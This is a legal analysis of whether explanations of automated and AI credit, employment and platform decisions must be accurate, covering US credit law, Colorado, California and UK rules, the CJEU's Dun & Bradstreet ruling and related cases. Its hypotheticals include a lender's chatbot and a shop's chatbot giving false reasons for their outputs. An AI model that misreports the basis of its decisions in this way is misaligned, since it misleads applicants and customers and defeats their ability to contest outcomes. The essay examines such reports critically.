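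The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B. After the financial crisis, Congress transferred most of the responsibility for it to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which republished the rules as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). The Federal Reserve's parallel version, which applies to certain car dealers, is still in force (eCFR, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*). The CFPB's latest amendments took effect on 21 July 2026. As proposed in November 2025, they concerned what counts as discrimination, not refusal notices. The accuracy sentence in the August 2026 commentary is the same as in the CFPB's text of November 2025.

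### What an accurate notice contains

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. In the notice, it can give the reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender does not have to give a fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. If a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may cite only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason.

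One comparison the commentary accepts is with people who only just passed. Suppose they have, on average, an income of 40 thousand (+80) and two recent applications (−40), and half of them have a new address (an average of −15). Their average score is 600 + 80 − 40 − 15 = 625. Compared with them, the refused applicant loses 20 points on credit applications, 15 on address and none on income. A correct notice would list the number of recent applications and the length of residence, but not income.

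A comparison with everyone who applied could put income back on the list. The lender may choose either comparison, so two different notices about the same refusal might both comply. A notice that said only "your income was too low" seems unlikely to comply, because it omits both of the larger factors.

The US rule requires the lender to identify the right factors, but not to give their weights or a counterfactual, so a correct notice can still be of little practical use. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, because the commentary does not require it to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It also does not have to disclose that a settled address alone would have been enough for approval.

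Many lenders use checklists for these notices, but Regulation B's Appendix C, reproduced by CustomsMobile, does not let them tick the closest reason when none is accurate. If a lender considers only references from banks, for example, it must write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". An applicant given the second reason might waste time getting a reference from a finance company.

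The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If the hypothetical lender's software approves an applicant and a loan officer then refuses them, the notice must give the officer's reasons, even if the software scored some of the same factors. If the software neither approves nor refuses the applicant, and the officer refuses them after a further assessment, the notice must give reasons from both stages.

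Language models fit this scheme badly. The commentary has one set of rules for credit scoring systems, where the factors are known, and another for "judgmental" systems, where the reasons must relate to what the person deciding actually reviewed. A language model that reads a whole application and recommends a refusal has no list of scored factors and isn't a person. The general rule about factors "actually considered or scored" would still apply, so the lender would have to establish what the model considered. The model's own explanation may not report this accurately.

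The accuracy comment covers the reasons a lender discloses under the notice rule. The lender therefore broke Regulation B if it relied on the chatbot's message as its statement of reasons. If it had already sent a correct notice, the chatbot's later remark about income probably falls under the general law on misleading statements, such as the Federal Trade Commission Act.

### Lawsuits and honest mistakes

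A refused applicant can sue under ECOA within five years for actual damages, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000. In a class action, punitive damages are limited to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. A successful applicant also recovers legal costs. Actual loss from a wrong reason is often hard to prove, so the punitive damages and costs may make a claim worth bringing. ECOA also preserves the applicant's ability to obtain the lender's credit standards through court disclosure, so a claimant may be able to compare the notice with those standards. Public authorities can act too, as the CFPB has through its examinations and Massachusetts did in its 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest.

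Regulation B excuses an inadvertent error in a notice. The error must be mechanical, electronic or clerical, which can include a computer malfunction but not a mistake about what the law requires. The lender must show that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to prevent it, and must correct the error as soon as possible after finding it.

This defence would fit a printing fault that swapped two applicants' reasons. It fits less well when a chatbot invents reasons, at least if the lender never compared the chatbot's answers with the scores. It is weaker still when an after-the-fact method ranks factors wrongly because it approximates the model poorly, since the software worked as designed and the lender chose to rely on it.

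Under another exception, a lender that sends its notice through a third party, such as a broker, is not liable for the third party's mistake if the lender supplied the necessary information accurately and on time and had reasonable procedures to prevent violations. This does not help a lender whose software supplier gave it the wrong reasons, because in that case the false information went from the third party to the lender.

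### Key factors in a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 governs the files that credit bureaus keep on consumers. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* lists the situations in which a lender must send a notice under the Act, such as when a refusal rests wholly or partly on a bureau's report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or up to five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. The statute defines key factors as those that hurt this consumer's score, listed in order of their effect on it, so an inaccurate list does not meet the definition.

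But key factors are the reasons for a credit score, and ECOA requires a lender to give the reasons for its own decision. Suppose the hypothetical lender also buys a bureau score, which high card balances lowered more than anything else, but the lender's own formula ignores balances. "High card balances" would then be an accurate key factor but a false reason for the refusal. The CFPB's commentary accordingly states that neither disclosing key factors nor disclosing the use of a credit report satisfies the duty to give specific reasons.

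The FCRA also covers refusals based on information from other outside sources, such as an employer. The act's words "clearly and accurately", which a Federal Reserve document on these duties repeats, apply to the lender's disclosure that the applicant has a right to ask for reasons. If the applicant asks, the lender must disclose the nature of the information it used. Consumers have less power to enforce these duties than those under ECOA, because most courts have held that consumers cannot sue over a lender's FCRA notice.

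### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB explained in two circulars how the ECOA rules apply to AI. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that a lender relying on one must be able to validate the approximation. Circular 2023-03 dealt with checklists of reasons. In one example, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, and the lender cites insufficient income. The CFPB thought this would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of its link to earnings.

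On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars had never been binding law, and their withdrawal did not change the regulation or the commentary. A lender must still give the actual reasons, even if it uses a model that it cannot explain.

Lenders and applicants lost the regulator's view on a technical question. The commentary does not address approximations or how closely an explanation method must track the model. An applicant's lawyer can still make a good argument that unvalidated reasons are not accurate reasons, but can no longer cite current CFPB guidance for it.

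### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI decisions, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It would have required a deployer to give the principal reasons for any adverse decision in fields such as employment, housing and lending, including how, and how much, the AI system contributed. The law never took effect. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, and the attorney general then promised not to enforce it while a replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). A federal court had blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

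The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law on 14 May and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then request details such as the system's name and developer and the sources of the data, and can seek human review.

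The statute no longer includes the duty to give principal reasons, and it does not expressly require the description of the decision and the system's role to be correct. The human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the system's output, but the deployer does not have to pass them on to the person affected. An employer could write, "Software ranked the applicants and we interviewed the top ten." This describes the decision and the system's role but gives no reason that could be false. If the employer misdescribed that role, it would be easy to argue that the statute implies a duty of accuracy, since it requires a description of the role the system "played".

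The state attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect, and these may restore what the legislature removed. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require a deployer to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. A deployer that could not accurately explain why its system influenced the decision would be in breach. If a reason involved a score, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord who doubles a tenant's deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 must disclose that score, along with the rental history and credit score that produced it.

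The draft rule would be the most explicit accuracy rule for AI explanations outside credit, but it has a gap. A deployer that sends an FCRA notice need only add the information about the system and the person's rights. For example, an employer whose software uses consumer reports to pick 10 of 87 candidates sends FCRA notices to the other 77. The FCRA does not require these notices to explain the rejection, so the 77 candidates would get no principal reasons. Lenders can also use their federal notice, but this matters less because ECOA already requires accurate reasons.

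The August wording is not yet law. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* invited comments until at least 26 October. Businesses might argue that the attorney general cannot reinstate a duty the legislature dropped. The counterargument would be that the statute left the "specific elements" of these disclosures to rulemaking.

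The US Chamber of Commerce has already objected to other parts of the revised draft as going beyond the statute. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it opposes giving people their final scores on request, arguing that someone could use a score to reverse-engineer the model. This concern has some merit, but an applicant who has the score as well as the inputs is also much better placed to notice when an explanation is inconsistent with them.

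Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado act. Until 2030, a business generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins, provided the violation can be fixed and was not knowing or repeated. The act gives people no new right to sue over a false explanation. They can have wrong data corrected, such as a stranger's credit applications on their file, but not the resulting score or prediction.

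### California's access right

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions under the state's general privacy statute, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. On request, a business must tell a person what it used the system for, how the system processed their information to produce its output, what the outcome was, and how the business used the output. This information must include the parameters and the output. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's rules with Colorado's.

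This is a duty to provide information, and it at most implies a duty of accuracy. The implication is fairly strong, because an account of how a system processed one person's data has to match what happened to that data. California also goes further than Colorado's statute by giving people access to the parameters. For the hypothetical lender, those would presumably be the points per factor, which would show that income was the smallest shortfall.

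As Zweifel-Keegan explains, California's rules apply only if a system's output substantially replaces human decision-making, so a system is exempt if a human reviewer understands its output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the result. Small businesses are mostly exempt. The underlying statute also excludes personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs privacy at financial firms, so most consumer loan applications fall outside the rules even though the rules list lending as a significant decision.

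### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, then loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. Such decisions no longer need a contract, consent or specific legal authority, although Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on those that use sensitive data such as health records.

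In exchange, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision of this kind. The controller must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. "Information about" a decision is vaguer than reasons for it. A lender might claim to comply by telling an applicant only that its software had refused the application, but the applicant could hardly contest the refusal on that basis. The new articles do not expressly require the information to be correct. Article 22D lets the government add detail to the safeguards by regulation, so ministers could impose an accuracy rule without a new act.

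The older arguments for accuracy still apply, because the law retains the principles of fairness and of accurate personal data, and people can still request "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the EU Court of Justice read that phrase as a right to an explanation of the individual decision. A UK court may consider this reading but does not have to follow it.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, is clearer than the legislation. Its 2020 guide *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, written with the Alan Turing Institute, tells organisations that explanations should be truthful as well as meaningful. It also advises against models too complex to interpret unless supplementary tools can explain them well enough for the setting. The guide is not a statutory code, so a controller would not break the law merely by ignoring it. The regulator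 placed it under review after the 2025 Act.

Britain has no counterpart to ECOA's duty to give reasons. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit reference agency's information must tell them so and identify the agency, but need not say what in the file counted against them. The closest British equivalent to an express accuracy rule is the Financial Conduct Authority's requirement that the lenders it regulates communicate in a way that is clear, fair and not misleading. That requirement would cover the chatbot's remark about income as well as a formal letter, whether or not the lender had to explain its decision.

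## Court judgments on explanations of automated decisions

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that people who face fully automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Even a clear explanation of some other procedure does not meet that standard. The case concerned a customer who was given an explanation that seemed to contradict the decision about her. The judges did not say how closely an explanation must match the system, or whether the customer could insist on enough information to check the explanation. Most other European cases on automated decisions concern explanations that were missing or too vague. American courts have more experience with false reasons, but mainly in cases where they suspected a cover-up.

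### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the courts call CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The agency appealed, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already sent her.

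The agency had told CK her score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency, holding that this information did not enable her to understand how the score came about. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, and CK took the matter to the Vienna Administrative Court.

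That court noticed that the information the agency had given CK was inconsistent with the refusal. The figures she received showed a very good credit standing, but the agency's actual profile of her had led to the conclusion that she could not afford €10 a month. The court saw clear indications that the information was contrary to the facts.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information CK would need. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. Following this list, the hypothetical lender would disclose the formula, the applicant's values of +80, −60 and −30, and the fact that any stay of under a year at an address lowers the score by the same 30 points. The applicant could then recalculate the score of 590.

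The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to supply the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, presumably because a formula that fits one person's score may still be wrong. If the formula reproduced those scores too, CK would have good reason to believe it was correct.

The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can tell from it whether it is accurate. The court considered information accurate if the decision "was actually based on the information provided", which is almost exactly the definition of fidelity. It feared that if people could not check this, any company could send out incorrect information and the right would be useless.

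### What the Court of Justice decided

The judgment's central holding, in paragraphs 58 and 66, is that a person can require the controller to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in using their data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The English text of the GDPR refers only to "the logic involved". The judges took "procedure" and "principles" from the Czech and Polish versions.

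The court argued mainly from the purpose of an explanation, which is to help people use their right to contest an automated decision. They cannot make full use of that right unless they understand the reasons that led to the decision (paragraph 56). This argument supports accuracy at least as strongly as clarity, since making a false reason easier to read only makes people more likely to contest the decision on the wrong grounds.

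The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so under paragraph 59 a company cannot simply send a complex formula or describe every step of the process. The Vienna expert's list would therefore not have been enough without some explanation in ordinary language. Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used, and complexity does not remove the duty to explain.

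"Your income was too low" fails this test. A bare list of all three factors in the lender's formula would pass on a literal reading, but it would not tell the applicant which factor led to the refusal. Such a list still seems inadequate, because the right described in paragraph 57 covers an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism.

In paragraph 62 the judges suggested that the Vienna court might find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, in which the firm tells CK how far a change in the data "taken into account" would have led to a different result. This helps firms with complex models, but it also lets them choose which true counterfactual to give, a risk the judges did not discuss. Read with paragraph 61, though, their suggestion seems to cover all the data the system took into account, not just one item the firm chooses.

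In paragraphs 64 and 65, the Court of Justice addressed the contradiction. It left the Vienna court to establish what had happened, but said that if CK had never received the profile the agency produced for the phone company, she could demand it under her right of access. She could also demand an explanation of the difference between that result and the one the agency had sent her, and the agency would have to describe how it had arrived at the real one. On this reasoning, a company that has given a false explanation cannot remedy the error just by withdrawing the explanation.

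The judgment sets no standard for how closely an explanation must match the real system, although paragraph 59 practically requires simplification. A firm that explains a complex model with a simpler imitation could therefore argue that it has only simplified. The applicant could reply that the imitation is a different procedure from the one "actually applied", so a reason drawn from it counts only if it was also a reason in the real system. The applicant's argument fits the wording better, but it does not settle how a court should treat an explanation that names the right factors in the wrong order.

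### Whether the person may check

Before the Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) proposed an answer that would have given CK a right to verify the information provided. In his view, the information must be complete enough for a person to check its accuracy and to see whether there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He would also have required the controller to describe how it weighted its criteria, a requirement the judges did not mention.

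Richard de la Tour would not have given CK the algorithm, because he thought that people without technical expertise could not understand it and that it would therefore not be meaningful to them. But it is hard to see how anyone could verify a causal link from a plain-language summary of the criteria and their weights. The expert in Vienna had thought that verification required the formula and, according to the Opinion, at least 25 comparable profiles that had not been anonymised. Richard de la Tour suggested anonymised examples instead, and accepted that a person might sometimes receive too little information for verification. In that case, he would have involved an authority or a court.

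The judges followed much of the Opinion. They adopted point 67, on a "genuine right to an explanation", almost word for word, but passed over point 68, which contains the argument for verification. They had also removed the mention of checking from the Vienna court's question, rephrasing it to ask whether CK was entitled to an "exhaustive explanation". They discussed verification only in paragraph 63, and only for the personal data that go into the decision. CK can check, for example, whether the agency has her correct date of birth, but the judges did not say whether she can check how the agency used it.

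A claimant could still argue for a right to verify. The Court of Justice of the European Union repeated in paragraph 53 that access must enable people to make sure that a controller processes their data lawfully, and they cannot do this by relying on the controller's word alone. However, the question of verification was directly before the Court, and it answered a different one. It also held that the formula alone is not an adequate explanation, although the formula is the most useful item for checking. National courts can still order more disclosure in a particular case, but individuals cannot count on it.

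So CK has a right to a true explanation, but no clear right to the means of discovering whether the one she receives is false. She could tell that something was wrong with hers because a very good score contradicts a refusal. The hypothetical applicant who is told that income was the problem has no such warning, because that explanation is plausible and consistent with the refusal.

### Contested secrets

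Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy from the start. Austria's data protection act generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice held in paragraph 75 that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case. Under paragraphs 74 and 76, a controller that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

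The Vienna court had hoped that the authority or court would also use this material to check independently whether the explanation was accurate. The answer mentions using it only to weigh interests. In practice, an authority that has the formula will almost certainly notice if the explanation describes something else, and the judgment does not prevent it from acting on the mismatch.

The duty to hand over material, however, applies only where a controller claims that the information it owes includes something protected. A controller that sends a short, false explanation and maintains that it is complete has made no such claim, so nobody receives the formula. The authority would then have to use its general power under the GDPR to demand all the information it needs, and it would first need a reason to be suspicious.

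### Whose score counts as the decision

Dun & Bradstreet owed CK an explanation even though it had not refused her anything itself. This duty followed from an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), which concerned Germany's best-known credit agency. As Richard de la Tour summarises it, an agency that automatically calculates how likely someone is to meet their payment commitments itself makes an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on the result when deciding whether to deal with that person.

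If the hypothetical lender bought its scores from an agency and refused everyone below 620, the agency would therefore have to explain the applicant's score of 590. The agency can more easily give an accurate explanation because it has the formula, which the lender may not have. But whether the agency owes an explanation depends on how the lender used the score, which the applicant may find difficult to prove.

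### Austrian and German rulings since the judgment

The Austrian data protection authority responded within two weeks with a circular for credit agencies, announcing that it would apply a high standard from then on (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It said that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough and that the explanation had to refer to the person's own case. In September 2025 the privacy organisation noyb reported that the authority had ruled against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier, after an automated rating had prevented a customer from getting an electricity contract. According to noyb (2025), the authority found the rating unlawful and ordered both companies to explain their decisions comprehensibly.

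Austria's highest administrative court has since made it harder for a case to reach the question of what an explanation must contain. Its June 2026 judgment (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) concerned a man who had asked a credit agency for information in 2021, two years after a mail-order company looked up his score. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a low score can lead to an automatic refusal. The Federal Administrative Court thought this was enough to uphold an order to explain the score.

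The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a specific decision about this man based on the score. Neither the possibility of such a decision nor the finding that scores were generally decisive for the agency's clients was enough. The court described this as its settled case law, citing rulings since December 2025.

This follows from Article 15(1)(h), which refers to the automated decisions covered by Article 22. But the burden is awkward for a shopper who sees only "payment by card" at the checkout. The shopper may not know that a score removed the other options, and would need information from the shop or the agency to find out. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach GDPR* (2025) reports that an Austrian consumer association sued the online shop Universal Versand, and that the Court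 of Justice must now decide whether automatically withholding certain payment options is an automated decision under the GDPR.

German courts also take a generous view of what an explanation must contain and a strict view of who can claim one. In April 2025, a regional court in Bavaria, LG Bayreuth (2025), ruled that a credit agency must explain which data affected a person's score, how, and with what weight. General information about the basis of the calculation was not enough, and trade secrecy did not excuse the agency from explaining. The court also considered compensation possible where opaque scoring leaves a person feeling powerless. Its ruling covers weight, which the Court of Justice had left out. An agency that named the right factors but reversed their importance would therefore be wrong about something the Bayreuth court expressly requires it to explain.

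Three months later, the appeal court in Munich was stricter on a related claim. OLG München (2025) held that Article 22 does not allow people to stop automated scoring as such. They first have to show specifically that another firm's decision about them rested solely, or at least decisively, on the score.

In these rulings, the courts and the Austrian authority considered whether someone owed an explanation and whether it was detailed enough. None of the rulings depended on whether an explanation was false. Requiring detail does indirectly help accuracy, because a detailed explanation contains more claims that could be wrong and that a claimant can check against the facts.

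### Drivers and a hidden account in Amsterdam

Dutch courts had begun to demand specific explanations before *Dun & Bradstreet*. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not satisfied that this review was more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions. It took a similar view of systems that set fares and allocated rides, and of the fraud scores that Ola gave its drivers.

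The companies had to tell drivers which factors counted and how heavily, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. The court did not accept trade secrecy as a general excuse. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for disobeying the order, because it had not adequately explained two deactivations.

The dispute about Uber's staff suggests that an explanation can name the right factors and still be unfaithful, because it misstates who or what made the decision. A driver who is told that a specialist examined the case and found fraud would naturally dispute the specialist's judgment. But if software flagged an unusual pattern of trips and an employee merely confirmed it, the driver would do better to explain the pattern.

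*Mekić v X* (2024) concerned a restriction that X had not told the user about. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher with a paid account on the platform, discovered that other users could no longer easily find him through its search function. He had shared a news article critical of an EU proposal on detecting child sexual abuse material, and X's automated systems had mistaken his post for prohibited content. X first replied to him in general terms and identified the post only later.

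The Amsterdam District Court decided two cases in Mekić's favour in July 2024. In one it held that X had broken its contract with him and had not given the statement of reasons that the Digital Services Act requires. In the other it treated the restriction as an automated decision that significantly affected him, so X owed him meaningful information under the GDPR. The court could rule for Mekić because X's first answers contained so little. A confident but wrong first answer, such as a claim that he had sent spam, would have raised the harder question of how he could disprove it.

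### The first cases on Article 86

In November 2024, before the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act had begun to apply, a district court in Sofia referred a case about it to the Court of Justice. The dispute was between the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria and a customer who had not paid his bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86.

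The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, several of them on that article. The Sofia court asks whether consumers may learn which algorithm calculated their bill and with what parameters. It also asks whether a court may demand the "black box data, the source code and the algorithm" from the company. Another question is whether a customer should have to pay part of the legal costs if the company explains its calculation only after suing them.

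None of the questions is directly about whether the explanation must be accurate. The one about source code comes closest, because a judge who had the code could compare it with what the company told its customer. If the answer is yes, courts could check explanations against the code, which *Dun & Bradstreet* did not clearly allow.

The case is poorly suited to deciding this question. Annex III does not list billing as a high-risk use, and software that adds up charges under a fixed tariff may not be an AI system. In December 2025, the Court of Justice found the Sofia court's second request in the same dispute manifestly inadmissible, because the Sofia court had not given enough information about why it needed an answer and how EU law related to the national rules (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). The first request was still pending in May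 2026, when Smith (2026) wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that it could not succeed on the basis of Article 86, "at least not yet".

The same Sofia court has also referred a dispute between two insurers, in which an expert used software to produce a report for the judge. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, sets out ten questions. One is whether Article 86 obliges the expert to give a full account of the algorithm, including elementary calculations. Another is whether checking the software's result against professional experience is enough. EU Law Radar doubts that the expert's software falls within Annex III on a literal reading, since the expert is not a judicial authority.

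If the judges answer the question about professional experience, their answer will matter well beyond expert reports. A loan officer who relies on long experience to confirm a refusal, like an expert who confirms that a figure looks right, has checked the decision but not the explanation.

The Sofia court also asks whether it may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not yet apply, and whether the AI Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but continue to have effects. The answers could bear on the disputed start date of Article 86 but might not settle the separate exemption for older systems.

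### Scores that teachers could not check

An American court came closer than the Court of Justice to requiring that people be able to verify automated decisions about them. The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with SAS software that compared their pupils' test results with the results it had predicted. The district used these ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. The district conceded that the information available to teachers was not enough for them to do so.

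In *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed a teachers' union's due process claim over computer-generated teacher scores to go to trial. The US Constitution requires a fair procedure before a public employer takes away a job in which the employee has a protected interest, and the judge reasoned that teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district accepted that errors in data or code could produce wrong scores, and it did not promptly correct an individual teacher's score because doing so could change other teachers' scores. The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

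The judge did not order SAS to reveal its code. He thought that if secret software is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop the public body from using it for such decisions while letting the code stay secret. This is simpler than the European weighing of interests, but harsher on the employer, which has to choose between its software and its freedom to dismiss people.

The ruling has a narrow reach because it binds no other court, came before any trial, and rests on the Constitution's due process guarantee, which restrains governments but not private lenders. The judge was also concerned with whether the scores were right, not whether they had been explained faithfully. A teacher who could recalculate a score from the real formula could check both. But the case does not establish how a court would treat a district that gave teachers a simplified account of the formula that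 did not match the software.

### False reasons in American law

American courts have long had to decide what happens when an employer or a government agency gives a reason for a decision that was not the real one. In *Reeves v Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), a company dismissed Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, saying he had kept poor attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate and that a manager involved in the dismissal had made hostile remarks about his age. A jury found age discrimination. An appeal court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court restored it.

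The Supreme Court held that if an employee establishes a basic case of discrimination, and the jury also has enough evidence to find the employer's stated reason false, the jury may, but need not, infer that the real reason was discrimination. An employer could still win if, for example, the evidence showed conclusively that it had acted for some other lawful reason. A false reason is therefore evidence of discrimination, but giving one does not in itself break the age discrimination law. An employer that dismissed someone out of personal dislike and blamed the attendance records would not have broken that law.

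*Department of Commerce v New York* (2019) applied a stricter standard to the federal government. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, said he wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census because the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that Ross had decided to pursue the question soon after taking office, and that his department had looked for another agency to request it.

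The Supreme Court rejected this explanation by five votes to four and sent the decision back. It did so because of what Chief Justice Roberts called the disconnect "between the decision made and the explanation given", and did not hold that a citizenship question was unlawful. Roberts wrote that agencies must give genuine reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinise them. This is one of the few American rulings outside credit law in which an unfaithful explanation was enough on its own to undo a decision. However, the majority stressed that courts should rarely look behind an agency's stated reasons, and that the evidence in this case was unusual.

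### Systems with no intention to deceive

Both Supreme Court cases involved people who knew, or should have known, why they had acted. An AI system that gives a wrong reason for its output has no motive to hide anything. For example, an employer's software might reject a job applicant mainly because of the year she left university, while an after-the-fact explanation method reports "insufficient experience". The applicant could then show that experience played no part and argue under *Reeves* that the employer was hiding age discrimination.

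The Supreme Court gave two grounds for the inference in *Reeves*, and they apply to explanations of automated decisions to different degrees. The first is that people who lie about a material fact often do so out of a sense of guilt. This has little force if the explanation method approximated the model badly and the employer believed the result. Many lower federal courts already hold that an honest mistake about the reason is not a pretext. The first ground applies again if the employer knew the explanations were unreliable and kept using them because they sounded better than the real ones.

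The second ground for inferring discrimination from a false explanation is that an employer is in the best position to know its own reasons, so if the stated reason is false, discrimination may be the most likely one left. With a complex model, though, the employer may know no more than the applicant about the reasons for a decision, and a fault in the explanation method is another likely cause of the false statement. Here the applicant would do better to rely on the evidence that the software used her graduation year, since that bears directly on age. The false explanation would then mainly be evidence that the employer did not understand its own system.

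The rule in *Department of Commerce* is harder to limit to deliberate deception. The Supreme Court's language about contrived reasons implies that someone contrived them, and the Court relied heavily on what Ross and his staff had done. But the Court said the rule was meant to let outsiders scrutinise the real grounds for a decision, and an honest error prevents that as much as a lie does. If a federal agency used a model to refuse a benefit and its letter cited a factor the model had not used, a claimant could reasonably ask a court to set the refusal aside because the agency had given no genuine explanation. That would extend the precedent, and a court might prefer to set the refusal aside on a more ordinary ground, such as a lack of support in the record for the stated reason.

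Under European data protection law, the right to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" does not depend on anyone's state of mind. A controller that gives a wrong explanation by honest mistake has still not given the person the explanation it owes. Fault does matter for fines, but the threshold is well below an intention to deceive. The Datenschutzbehörde warned credit agencies in its circular that it can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not the company realised it was breaking the GDPR. The company's directors need not have known about the conduct. A lender that had never compared its chatbot's explanations with its scores would struggle to plead ignorance under that test, particularly after a customer had pointed out a contradiction.

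## Consumer law on misleading statements about how a system works

Consumer law's general rules on misleading statements apply even if a customer had no right to an explanation. They usually do not require an intention to deceive, but the falsehood must be one that could affect a consumer's choice. The rules protect people as consumers, so a rejected job applicant usually cannot rely on them.

### The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

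Article 5 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29) prohibits unfair business practices towards consumers, including misleading ones. Under Article 6, a practice can mislead because it contains false information, or because its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even if every stated fact is correct. The deception must concern a listed subject, such as the product's main characteristics, its price or the "motives for the commercial practice". It must also be likely to lead the consumer to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

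Suppose a shop's chatbot recommends a vacuum cleaner "because it has the strongest suction in your price range". The cleaner does have the strongest suction, but the shop's software ignored suction and picked the model with the highest profit margin. A regulator could argue that the false reason deceives customers about the shop's motives. The shop would reply that the reason made no difference to customers because they got exactly the cleaner it described. But a customer who knew about the margin might well have looked at other models, and the Court of Justice interprets "transactional decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), it held that the term covers even the decision to enter a shop.

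The hypothetical lender's chatbot, which blamed the applicant's income, is a harder case. A year spent seeking a pay rise is not a transactional decision, but the term includes a decision not to act. The false reason affects such decisions, because an applicant who knew about the deduction for a new address might have reapplied as soon as it expired or gone straight to a lender that ignores addresses.

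EU consumer law treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can still impair such a person's decisions. This makes it harder for a firm to argue that a fluent explanation would not have misled a sensible customer.

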